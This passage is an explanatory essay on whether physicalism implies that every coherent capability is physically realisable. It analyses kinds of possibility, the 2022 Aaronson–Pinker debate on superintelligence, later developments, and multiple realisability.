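# Physicalism and the principle that any coherent capability is physically realisable

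## What does the principle say, and which kinds of possibility does it connect?

According to the principle that any coherent capability is physically realisable, if a capability can be described without contradiction, then some physical system could have it. People mostly encounter the principle in arguments about artificial intelligence, where it is used to support the inference that, since minds are physical and a mind far more capable than ours involves no contradiction, such a mind could exist.

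One such argument took place in 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated on Aaronson's blog whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson imagined devices that do everything important that people do, only much better. "Provided we're physicalists", he wrote, he did not see how anyone could reject that scenario as physically unrealisable. His remark connects physicalism, a view about what the world consists of, to a claim about what is physically possible. Whether physicalism supports that claim depends a good deal on which of several meanings "possible" has.

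### Physicalism, capability and superintelligence

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists is physical or is fixed by what is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* entry illustrates this with the philosopher David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. The arrangement of the dots determines whether the picture is symmetrical or cluttered. Physicalists think that the physical facts determine the facts about minds, organisms and economies in the same way, a relation that philosophers call supervenience. Most physicalists think that this is true of our world but could have been false.

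A capability is something a system can reliably do, described by its results and not by its mechanism. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, makes this idea exact as part of a proposal to restate physics in terms of which transformations can be caused and which cannot. He defines a task as a set of pairs, each joining an input state to an output state. A system can perform the task if it turns every listed input into one of the outputs paired with it, and can do so again afterwards. For example, to perform the task {p → q, q → r, q → s}, a system must turn p into q and turn q into either r or s, but it may do anything with other inputs. Because the system must be able to repeat the task, a machine whose battery runs down with use lacks the capability in this sense, though it may be able to perform a related task whose inputs include a charged battery.

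The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition, too, concerns only results, as does the example that Aaronson (2022) gives instead of a definition in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*: a program that says whatever Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster, so that with the physics Einstein knew in 1904 it would arrive at special relativity in a few hours.

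### Four kinds of possibility that nest, and one that does not

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten true sentences about what is impossible. For example, nobody can be both a bachelor and married, nothing can travel faster than light, and one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour. The first is impossible because of what "bachelor" means, the second because of a law of nature, and the third because of the state of aircraft engineering. The table sorts such cases by what something must be compatible with to count as possible.

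| Kind of possibility | What it requires | Something that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The description contains no contradiction | A square circle |
| Metaphysical | Things could have been so, given what they are, even under other laws of nature | Gold with 78 protons |
| Physical | The actual laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone can bring it about | A perpetual motion machine |
| Technological | Someone can build it from given resources, with given knowledge, by a given date | A London to New York flight of under an hour, with today's aircraft |

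Each row is stricter than the row above it. Whatever engineers can build obeys the laws, whatever obeys the laws could have been so, and whatever could have been so has a consistent description:

technological ⇒ physical ⇒ metaphysical ⇒ logical

The implications marked by the arrows do not hold in reverse. Each example in the table meets the conditions in the rows above its own but fails the condition in its own row. An argument from "the description is consistent" to "physics allows it" therefore needs a further premise.

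In ordinary geometry, a square cannot also be a circle, because its boundary points are not all the same distance from the centre. But this depends on what "distance" means. Aaronson remarks that a boss who demanded a square circle might be content with a circle in the 1-norm, which measures a point's distance from the centre as |x| + |y|. The points where |x| + |y| = 1 form a square standing on one corner. We therefore have to say what the words in a description mean before we can test it for contradiction, and this is harder for "intelligence" than for "circle".

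Reasoning alone reveals no contradiction in the idea of gold with 78 protons; chemists had to investigate to learn how many protons gold has. But if having 79 protons is part of what it is to be gold, as the philosopher Saul Kripke's work led many to accept, then a metal with 78 would be something else, whatever the laws of nature were.

A law of physics rules out the perpetual motion machine. Deutsch compares two true explanations of why an inventor's machine will not run: an axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, or the machine would violate a conservation law. An inventor who knows only about the axle may waste years on better axles. The machine is physically impossible because the conservation law rules out every design.

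No physical law rules out the very fast aircraft, but nobody has built it. Even a machine that could be built may never be. Pinker's example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s. Pinker thought it was physically possible, but so difficult to build, and of such doubtful benefit, that we will almost certainly never have one. Aaronson calls achieving superintelligence "merely" an engineering question (the quotation marks are his), which leaves open whether it faces similar difficulties.

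Some philosophers would merge the rows for physical and metaphysical possibility. Necessitarians hold that the laws of nature could not have been different, often because they think a property's causal powers are essential to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, someone who imagines massive bodies disobeying the law of gravitation has really imagined bodies with a different property, "schmass", that resembles mass. Philosophers still dispute necessitarianism, but it would give the principle little help. A perpetual motion machine would be metaphysically as well as physically impossible, but its description would still contain no formal contradiction.

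Epistemic possibility, meaning what may be true for all we know, falls outside this nesting. The philosopher Williamson gives an example in *Modal Science*. Let n name the actual number of inhabited planets. For all we know, n is 1, and for all we know, it is 2 or more. But n is just a number. If it is 29, it could not have been less than 2, because 29 could not have been less than 2. So one of the two options is impossible in every non-epistemic sense, and we cannot tell which. Conversely, life might never have arisen on Earth, although we know that it did.

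The distinction is easy to miss in practice. Aaronson wrote that he saw no reason of physics or logic why superintelligence could never correspond to anything real. Strictly, this means only that he knew of no obstacle. Coming from someone who knows the physics, that is good evidence that the laws permit superintelligence, but concluding that they do takes a further step.

### Physical possibility in symbols

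A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Write α for the actual world and Ω(α) for the set of possible worlds that obey α's fundamental laws, a notation close to the one that the philosopher of physics Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, uses. For any state of affairs S:

S is physically possible ⇔ S holds in at least one world w in Ω(α)

The worlds in Ω(α) have to be metaphysically possible. On Williamson's definition, S is physically possible when S and the laws of physics could, metaphysically, hold together. He shows that even logical consistency with the laws is too weak a condition. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two old names for Venus, and the laws mention neither, so "Hesperus is a quark" and "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" are both logically consistent with the laws. But nobody wants to count either as physically possible.

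### Starting conditions and resources

The formula keeps only the laws fixed, while everyday uses of "can" keep much more fixed. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) proposed that something can happen if it is compossible with certain facts, meaning that it and they could hold together. Which facts count depends on context. Lewis could speak Finnish, given his larynx and nervous system, whereas an ape could not, given its own. But he could not speak it given the further fact that he never learned the language. The more facts one keeps fixed, the fewer things remain possible, which is also why the four kinds of possibility nest.

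Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that this is too generous as an account of ability. He points out that an ape's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with the facts about its larynx, and that anyone's speaking Finnish is compatible with Donald Trump's being President, which does not show who can speak it. The ape example seems answerable, because Garrett reads "compossible" as bare logical compatibility, and facts about a larynx together with the laws of nature may well exclude Finnish. The presidential example is harder to answer. Compatibility with a set of facts does not give any particular system an ability, so a proof that the laws allow some capability would leave open which systems, if any, have it.

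A difficult question for the principle is whether the fixed facts include the universe's actual starting state. Physicists usually separate the laws of motion from the initial conditions. If the initial conditions can vary, Ω(α) contains an enormous range of histories. Some philosophers treat the Past Hypothesis, that the universe started in a state of very low entropy, as a law. That narrows the range, but *The Cosmic Void* (2021), also by Chen, notes that infinitely many microscopic starting states are still compatible with it.

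Chen goes further and constructs a theory, the Everettian Wentaculus, in which a simple law selects exactly one initial state for a branching quantum universe and the dynamics determine the rest. Then Ω(α) = {α}, meaning that there is only one physically possible history, branches included. A machine that appears in none of its branches is physically impossible, even if no equation of motion rules it out. Chen adds that if this theory is empirically equivalent to other quantum theories, no experiment could show whether it describes our universe.

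If "possible" means possible given both the laws of physics and the universe's actual starting state, then asking whether there could be a superintelligence is close to asking whether there is one at some time, in some branch. The principle is only interesting on the looser reading, which fixes the laws but lets the starting state vary.

Resource requirements can also make it unclear whether to call something possible. A computer that needs more matter than our galaxy contains, for example, may break no physical law. Deutsch addresses this by including resources in the specification of a task. The specification must state which energy sources and waste products are permitted, so that a device with an external power supply does not count as a perpetual motion machine. By the same rule, proving theorems at a certain rate on twenty watts is a different capability from proving them at that rate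 on the output of a star, and the laws of physics might allow only one of them.

### Three versions of the principle

With these distinctions in hand, the opening statement turns out to cover three claims of very different strength.

- Unrestricted principle: every capability that has a contradiction-free description is physically possible.
- Law-bound principle: every coherent capability that no law of nature forbids is physically possible.
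- Comparative principle: where physical systems already have a capability, others can have much more of it, up to limits set by law.

The perpetual motion machine is enough to refute the unrestricted principle, because the description "a wheel that drives a generator for ever without fuel" contains no contradiction, yet no such wheel can exist. Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, also holds that a law's empirical content lies in what it forbids. If everything consistent were physically possible, the laws of physics would forbid only contradictions, which logic already excludes, so physics would have no content of its own. Neither side of the 2022 debate held the unrestricted principle. Aaronson and Pinker both treated the perpetual motion machine as something one can define but not realise, although they disagreed about whether to call it "coherent".

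A defender could reply that perpetual motion no longer seems coherent once one understands what energy is. That may be right, but then coherence requires consistency with the laws of nature, and the defender is now defending the law-bound principle.

The law-bound version of the principle is close to true by definition. "Physically possible" means "allowed by the laws", and the laws allow whatever they don't forbid. Deutsch's definition makes the link even tighter. It counts a task as possible if the laws set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it and remain able to perform it again, and as impossible otherwise. "No law forbids it" has to refer to the laws taken together, because conservation of energy alone would permit an engine that turned all the heat of the sea into work, but the second law of thermodynamics forbids it. The law-bound principle also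 fails if one makes possibility depend on the actual starting state as well as the laws.

Accepting that a coherent capability is possible if no physical law forbids it commits a person to almost nothing. It is valid to argue that superintelligence is coherent, that no law forbids it, and that it is therefore possible, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the second premise. The usual evidence for that premise is that no *known* law forbids superintelligence, which shows only that it is epistemically possible.

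The comparative principle is a substantive claim about the world that could be false. It starts from an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by giving an instance of it. Human beings reason, so physical systems can reason. The principle then adds that physical systems could far exceed the instance, which is not true of every capability. A large electric motor already turns more than nine tenths of its electrical input into motion, and no successor can do much better because the limit is 100 per cent. To apply the principle to intelligence, a person has to hold that intelligence comes in amounts, which Pinker denies, and that human brains are well below the limit set by physical law. Aaronson gives biological reasons for thinking they are. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all constrained the brain, and evolution did not optimise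 it for algebraic number theory.

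## Why did Steven Pinker call superintelligence incoherent, and how did Scott Aaronson reply?

The debate grew out of emails about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had been finding silly mistakes in its output, and the blogger Scott Alexander expected larger models to stop making them. Pinker explained his view in an essay, which Aaronson published in June 2022 with his own reply and Pinker's answer. A second round followed in July, and commenters continued the argument under both posts.

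In an essay for a volume on Norbert Wiener's book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Pinker endorsed the computational theory of mind, which holds that information processing is enough to explain intelligence. Aaronson assumed the same theory, so physicalism was not in dispute. They disagreed about whether "superintelligence" describes anything that could exist, partly because of the word "coherent".

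### Mechanisms, goals and environments

In June Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He said most definitions he had seen either were circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", which leaves "smarter" unexplained, or credited a machine with a mystical power to solve any problem. He suggested that intelligence is something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", where using information means performing computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and the statistical regularities of the world.

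On this definition, something is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so they have to come from outside the system. Nor can any physical system foresee everything that will happen in its world. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets", not an all-purpose "wonder algorithm".

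The definition seems reasonable, but the conclusion does not quite follow from it. The commenter Andrew Gauthier pointed out that the same basketball player can devise strategies under both sets of rules, drive a car and empty a dishwasher. Even if a strategy is good only relative to a goal and an environment, the system that produces strategies can handle many different goals and environments. Pinker's argument does rule out a machine that is omniscient or best at everything, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require such a machine, and Aaronson did not defend the idea of one.

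Pinker also asked why anyone would want to copy human intelligence. He argued that a mechanical engineer has no reason to duplicate the fragile human body, and that nobody cares whether the best automatic driver would also make a good babysitter. If he is right, people may never build a system with the full human range of abilities, but a lack of demand is no reason to think that such a system is physically impossible.

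### Einstein, a thousand times faster

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. He offered one example, a sped-up Einstein, which a computer could produce, "if nothing else", by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. He didn't think it mattered that nobody can scan that brain now. The simulated Einstein would have a comfortable simulated study, correspond with human physicists and propose experiments to them. It would discover general relativity a few days after special relativity, and within a year it would have done as much thinking as Einstein could have done in a millennium at his peak.

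He then added emulations of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker himself, all equally fast and able to talk to thousands of copies of themselves. Such a community would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth, he thought, and that was enough to call its members superintelligences. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Einstein's brain produced his theories by a physical process.
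2. A computer could carry out the same process, if the computational theory of mind is true.
3. The computer could run that process a thousand times faster.
4. A community of such emulations would count as superintelligent.

Aaronson used emulation only to show that the word "superintelligence" describes something that could exist, which leaves a question of engineering. He did not expect engineers to build AI by emulation. He allowed that someone could accept all this and still think superintelligence an amusing fantasy, unlikely for millennia.

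Pinker accepted that brains are physical and that they compute. He remarked that AI research was not heading towards emulated Einsteins, which is true but does not affect the argument. His main objection was that a faster Einstein might not deserve to be called a "superintelligence". In many areas, he wrote, "Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's later views on quantum physics and his belief that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell once proposed that the United States threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to world government, and an emulated Russell would reach the same idea, only within nanoseconds.

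The objection works against a lone Einstein, because Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, and speed does not turn a physicist into a statesman. It is weaker against the whole community of emulations, whose members excel at different things. But Aaronson's argument still depends on their combined advantages covering most of what we care about, and he did not argue for that in detail.

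Pinker next objected that going through possible scientific theories a thousand times faster would barely reduce the time needed to find a true one, because the number of theories grows exponentially with their complexity. He argued that progress depends on looking in the right places, which takes quality of thought as well as speed. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the program in the thought experiment emulates Einstein and so is already as good as he was at finding shortcuts through the space of theories. The extra speed is added to that ability. Aaronson could have imagined a program with better shortcuts than Einstein's, but he "didn't want to posit anything that might not be possible".

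That reply answers the objection as Pinker stated it. Aaronson added that if an emulated Einstein is possible, "then it can be sped up a thousandfold". This further claim does require a premise about hardware, which Pinker did not challenge, because the idea of a computation doesn't determine how fast matter can perform it.

Davis raised a related worry in the comments. A scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution would, if run a thousand times faster, probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a fast Einstein would have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day, but thought nobody could be confident how much more would have followed. Davis also argued that a great novel draws on a lifetime of experience, so running Jane Austen again might never yield *Middlemarch*. Aaronson conceded that a thousand extra years might have added little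 to what Einstein actually achieved, but called this a radical position, not a reasonable default.

Pinker's most durable objection was that experiments limit how fast science can progress. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials deliver data at a rate set by the physical world, and scientists need those data to decide which theories are worth exploring. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold", he wrote. Aaronson had already granted part of this when he said that his sped-up Einstein would experience an excruciatingly long wait for results.

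How much the delay matters probably varies by field. One commenter, Mateus Araújo, dated the theoretical basis of special relativity to 1862, 43 years before Einstein published the theory, and suggested that a faster thinker could have avoided most of that wait. The example somewhat overstates what faster thinking could have done, because physicists learned a good deal from experiments in between. Faster thinking would not obviously shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

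All of this limits what the emulations could accomplish, but it doesn't count against their possibility. Aaronson came to see what they could accomplish as the real issue. He wrote to Davis that how much power pure intellectual ability has to shape the world was "the entire question, or nearly so", and that he had no knockdown argument for his side.

### IQ scores and Superman

Pinker had long defended *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. The July round began when the writer Sarah Constantin asked why *g*, if it measures something real, should stop making sense just above the highest human score.

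In the answer that Aaronson posted, Pinker said that *g* describes differences among humans within their narrow range, and compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines also tend to have good sound systems, but that correlation doesn't explain how an engine works, and extrapolating the rating to a "supervehicle" wouldn't help anyone build one. He added that if superintelligence just meant an extremely high IQ score, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

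Pinker then argued that being able to list Superman's powers, such as flight, X-ray vision and superhuman strength, and to recognise a being who had them, does not mean that one advanced physiology could provide them all. Nor does the fact that steroids increase speed and strength mean that a high enough dose would produce Superman. We have machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and the concept of a "superpower" would be useless for understanding them. Superman, Pinker wrote, is "defined by human imagination, not by an understanding of how things work".

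The analogy is a good warning against inferring from a list of impressive abilities that a single mechanism lies behind them, or that improving one will improve the rest. But a capability defined by its results does not need a single mechanism. A commenter named Ilay imagined a "superstrong machine" that beats humans at every physical task. Machines already beat us at each task separately, and Ilay thought that nobody had combined them in one body because it would be difficult and there is no demand for it. Aaronson had made a similar argument in June. He supposed that every AI stays a narrow gadget, but that for any goal one can name, from proving a theorem to writing a hit comedy, some gadget outperforms the best humans. He thought that humans would then live in something like an AI-run retirement home, whether or not the word "intelligence" refers to one thing.

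Aaronson also pointed out that we would seem to have superpowers to someone from a few centuries ago. For example, we can summon any of several billion people onto a handheld screen. In *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a blogger who shared Pinker's preference for mechanisms granted that the idea of intellectual superpowers is coherent, but thought the debate had become about definitions and "even, if you will, metaphysics".

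### Three meanings of "coherent"

Pinker had insisted that he was not quibbling about words. He wrote that one can define "superintelligence", just as one can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and could even recognise it on seeing it. But he denied that being able to define or recognise superintelligence shows the idea to be "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable".

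Aaronson replied that by "coherent" he meant, roughly, "we could recognize it if we saw it". By that standard, miracles and perpetual motion machines are coherent but presumably not realisable, while a square circle is incoherent. Pinker's concession surprised him, because he had understood Pinker to say in June that nobody could recognise a superintelligence. As a test case, he suggested something as far beyond von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person.

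Philosophers more often use "coherent" to mean free of contradiction, which differs from both of those senses. A particle that interacts with nothing involves no contradiction, but nobody could ever recognise one. The principle that any coherent capability is physically realisable means something different in each sense.

| Meaning of "coherent" | Who uses it | What becomes of the principle |
|---|---|---|
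| Free of contradiction | Most philosophers | False: a perpetual motion machine has a consistent description |
| Recognisable if seen | Aaronson | False: we could recognise a perpetual motion machine |
| Physically realisable | Pinker | True but empty: what is physically realisable is physically realisable |

If Pinker uses "incoherent" to mean "not physically realisable", then calling superintelligence incoherent only states his conclusion. The support has to come from his other arguments, which concern mechanisms, experiments and costs.

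Pinker had a fair complaint about Aaronson's usage, though. He compared it to the standard of Potter Stewart, the US Supreme Court judge who said of obscenity that he knew it when he saw it. By that standard, someone could claim that they would recognise a square circle, since it would have four equal perpendicular sides and every point on it would be equidistant from the centre. Each test is clear, but nothing can pass both. Recognisability is evidence that a thing is possible only if we already know that there could be such a thing to see. Aaronson conceded that one could call "square circle" a coherent concept that, for logical reasons, never applies to anything.

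Pinker then explained that he considered superintelligence incoherent in the way superpowers are, because it "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world" and is a projection of our imagination. This adds a fourth meaning of "incoherent", and Aaronson answered it well by pointing out that nuclear bombs and digital computers also corresponded to nothing actual when people first imagined them. A sceptic in the nineteenth century could have asked why anyone would bundle playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations into one imagined device, as if the same "superpower" would enable them all. A single mechanism did turn out to enable them all, because a general-purpose computer can run any program, whereas Superman's powers have no such common basis.

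We can only find out which case intelligence resembles by looking at how minds and machines work. As evidence, Aaronson noted that language models had first struggled with arithmetic, then mastered it but failed at word problems with several steps, then mastered those but not yet elite competitions. People go through the same sequence as they get better at mathematics, so he suggested it would be a bizarre coincidence if "mathematical ability" meant nothing outside human brains. Davis answered that the sequence had not been the same. GPT-3, unlike any child, did much worse on problems like (1 + 7) × 3 than on single operations with four-digit numbers, and another program could solve very difficult symbolic integrals without any notion of what a function was. On the evidence available in 2022, Davis seems to have had the stronger argument on this point.

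### "Provided we're physicalists"

Aaronson called perpetual motion coherent but unrealisable, so he cannot have believed that every coherent capability is realisable. His remark about physicalism must make a narrower claim. Perpetual motion has no working example, but the devices in his scenario do "much better" what humans already do, and humans do it by physical means if physicalism is true.

Human performance only proves that human-level performance is possible, so the words "much better" need separate support. Aaronson argued that an emulated brain could be sped up and that evolution left the human brain well short of what physics permits. Together with the existence proof, these claims give a version of the comparative principle for intelligence. The argument depends mostly on these two claims, because a physicalist could hold that our brains are already close to the limit.

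Aaronson also changed his premise. In June he made the emulated Einstein depend on the computational theory of mind, but in July he mentioned only physicalism, which is weaker because a person could believe that brains are wholly physical and still doubt that a computer program can reproduce everything they do. The change made no difference against Pinker, who accepts the computational theory, but it would matter against an opponent who rejects it.

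### Nuclear vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars

In the July comments, Aaronson quoted further replies from Pinker and answered them. Pinker agreed that it is foolish to say what technology will never do, but thought it equally foolish to extrapolate from imagination and ignore constraints, costs and benefits. He gave the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner as an example of a prediction that ignored them.

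He then used driving to show how hard it can be to automate even one human task. Driving has a simple goal, apparently straightforward inputs and just three degrees of freedom in the output. Companies had invested massively in automating it, with safety, convenience and profit as incentives, and Pinker would have expected them to succeed years earlier. Yet success still looked "years if not decades away", and their progress had come from engineering aimed at that particular problem. "Everything" includes many more tasks, and he doubted that the techniques behind recent successes would carry over to ones like curing cancer, because there are not half a trillion diseases with known cures on which to train a network.

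Aaronson thought that most of this came down to the timescale. The imagined nineteenth-century sceptic would have been right to warn computer designers that each of the device's uses was a wicked problem and that the work would take a century, but wrong to conclude that the device was incoherent. As he understood it, the best self-driving prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already close to human drivers in safety, and regulation and public fear would delay them more than technology would.

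By this stage Pinker had stopped arguing about physical possibility. He accepted that a device can be physically possible even if nobody builds it because it is difficult and hardly worth having. Even his verdict on Superman was a forecast that we will almost certainly never meet one. Aaronson had asked whether he was predicting that machines better than us at everything important would not arrive for thousands of years. Pinker gave no date. He expected some advances to surprise us, as the Moon landings did, and others never to arrive, like the nuclear vacuum cleaner.

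Aaronson did not know whether superintelligence would ever be real, but he saw "no reason of physics or logic" against it. A commenter named Max mistakenly attributed that remark to Pinker and wondered where the two men disagreed. The question was reasonable despite the mistake.

### What has happened since

In June 2022 Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, a forecast that has fared badly. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls one of Marcus's examples, in which GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. GPT-4 could answer correctly. But Pinker had added that even a model free of such blunders would not show that AI was approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is", so GPT-4's success refutes his forecast but not his conceptual claim.

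In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his view that most scenarios of AI catastrophe are preposterous. In a passage that Alexander quotes from the letter, Pinker sums up his side of the exchange with Aaronson by saying that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that its knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment. He does not use the word "incoherent" in that summary. In November he published a long essay on the subject, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, credits him with "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir", and Pinker had said much the same in 2022.

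Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that his argument requires no more philosophical notion of intelligence. He adds that the models best at translating languages also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. This is better evidence of a general ability than Aaronson had in 2022, and it counts against the idea that there are as many intelligences as goals. Pinker's comparison with car ratings still has some merit, because a correlation between skills does not explain how any of them works.

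Aaronson's remarks about mathematics have been tested more clearly. In 2022 he listed three things that would persuade him that the future belonged more to AIs than to us: proving the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers), designing novel fusion reactors from a vague description, and writing literary masterpieces by the thousand. He suggested revisiting the question in a decade, if not sooner. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs.

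Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner the evening before had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away, and he had answered that one should no longer be sure of such things. The proof meets the first of his three conditions. It does not test Pinker's argument about experiments, because a program can find and check a proof without waiting for data from the world, whereas a fusion reactor has to work when someone switches it on.

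## Does physicalism imply the principle?

Physicalism is neither sufficient nor necessary for concluding that Aaronson's scenario of far more capable machines is physically possible, although it removes one serious obstacle. His proviso, "Provided we're physicalists", wrongly suggests that a physicalist has to accept that possibility.

### What physicalists are committed to

Philosophers define physicalism exactly by comparing possible worlds. The simplest version counts physicalism as true of a world if every world physically identical to it is identical to it in all respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is too strict. There could surely be a world that matches ours physically but also contains some pure experience, cut off from everything else, that affects nothing. On the simplest version, the mere possibility of such a world would make physicalism false of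 our own. The philosopher Frank Jackson therefore proposed comparing only minimal physical duplicates, meaning worlds that match in every physical respect and contain nothing more:

Physicalism is true of a world w ⇔ every minimal physical duplicate of w is a duplicate of w in every respect

This definition compares w only with worlds that are physically identical to it. If our world never contains a superintelligence, any world that does contain one has its matter arranged differently, so the definition does not compare it with ours. A physicalist can therefore consistently believe either that our laws allow such a world or that they forbid it.

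Philosophers raise the same issue with a much smaller difference, a world exactly like ours except for one extra ammonium molecule in Saturn's rings. Nobody thinks the molecule would change who has a mind on Earth, but physicalism does not imply that it wouldn't. The usual reply is that we know this for reasons other than physicalism. If minds on Earth turned out to depend on molecules near Saturn, we would have been badly wrong about how the world works, but not about physicalism.

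Physicalism alone does not imply even that an atom-for-atom copy of Einstein's brain would think as he did. That claim also requires the assumption that what a brain can do depends on the brain and its immediate surroundings. Hardly anyone doubts this assumption, but the evidence for it comes from biology.

### A world of worms

We can show that physicalism does not imply the principle by describing a world where physicalism is true and the principle is false. One such world consists entirely of particles and has one law that ours lacks. Under this law, no connected system can store or pass on more information than roughly what the 300 or so neurons of a roundworm can handle. Any larger system scrambles its own signals. The limit also applies to groups, so worms cannot exceed it by working together. Animals in this world can crawl towards food and learn which smells go with it, but no arrangement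 of matter could play chess.

Physicalism is true of the worm world, because everything in it is physical and any minimal physical duplicate of it would contain the same worms doing the same things. The unrestricted principle is false there, because a chess player involves no contradiction but nothing in that world could play chess. The comparative principle is also false there, because the worms can learn but nothing in their world could learn much better.

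Deutsch (1985) argued similarly, in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, that we can build calculators only because the laws of physics "happen to" permit physical models of addition and multiplication. Under other laws we might still know of these operations and mention them in proofs, but we could not perform them. In 2012 he added that even if a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape) can simulate a world, that world might contain nothing able to compute its laws. For example, a laptop could simulate a few worms and their surroundings, although the simulated worms could never have a laptop.

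Necessitarians think the laws of nature could not have been different, so they may object that the worm world is impossible. But they can usually allow worlds whose particles have other properties and therefore obey other laws, and the worm world could be one of those.

A more natural objection is that we do not live in the worm world, since people exist. This rules out a ceiling at the level of worms, but not one just above what humans can do. In a world with that higher ceiling, physicalism would be true and human minds would exist, but anyone who inferred from these facts that much better minds were possible would be mistaken. We have good reasons to think that our own laws impose no such ceiling, but those reasons come from what we know about brains and computers.

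### What physicalism rules out

Physicalism does rule out one kind of obstacle, a non-physical ingredient in human abilities. According to Cartesian dualism, something non-physical in us helps to move our bodies. If that were so, engineers might copy a brain down to the last atom and still lack this essential ingredient, with no idea how to supply it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance to the idea of human-level AI.

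Physicalism also makes human minds an example of what matter can do. If it is true, a purely physical system produced the theory of relativity. A Cartesian dualist can instead credit the theory to Einstein's brain and soul together, which leaves open how much the brain could have done alone.

It does not follow that engineers could do the same work with a computer. The argument for that conclusion has at least four premises:

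1. Human reasoning is the work of a physical system.
2. Systems made of other materials could do the same work.
3. A computer could do it, because a computer can simulate any physical process.
4. A system that produces the right results has the capability, whatever goes on inside it.

Of the four premises, only the claim that human reasoning is physical work comes from physicalism. Even if all four are true, they imply only that a machine as capable as a human is possible.

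### The same work in other materials

The idea that a mind could run on other materials owes much to a 1967 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry, Putnam pointed out that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. The theory would need a single physical-chemical state common to all of them. Because its supporters thought the identities held by natural law, any creature that could physically exist and feel pain would also have to share that state, and such creatures might include silicon androids and Martians full of green slime. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the idea that different physical states can realise the same kind of mental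 state. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, used this idea to support their view. They argued that pain is like a mousetrap, which can be made from many materials as long as it catches mice.

This is weaker evidence about machines than it seems. Octopuses and people both think with neurons. The androids and Martians are imaginary, so citing them as proof that other materials could think assumes the conclusion. After a brain injury, a different structure often takes over a lost function, but this too shows only that neurons can replace other neurons. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that critics such as Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have questioned how widespread multiple realisability is, but judges that memory is probably multiply realisable, whereas water is not.

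Much of this dispute matters less for capabilities than for mental states. David Lewis defended brain-state theories by suggesting that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Later philosophers compared this with temperature, which is the average energy of moving molecules in a gas but something different in a solid or a plasma. If Lewis is right, Putnam's argument against brain-state theories fails, but different materials can still do the same job. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly whether or not it shares any mental state with an accountant. Machines that calculate, translate and prove theorems are better evidence than Putnam's Martians, because they show that these tasks do not require neurons. They do not show whether everything else people do can be done without neurons.

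### Can a computer simulate any physical process?

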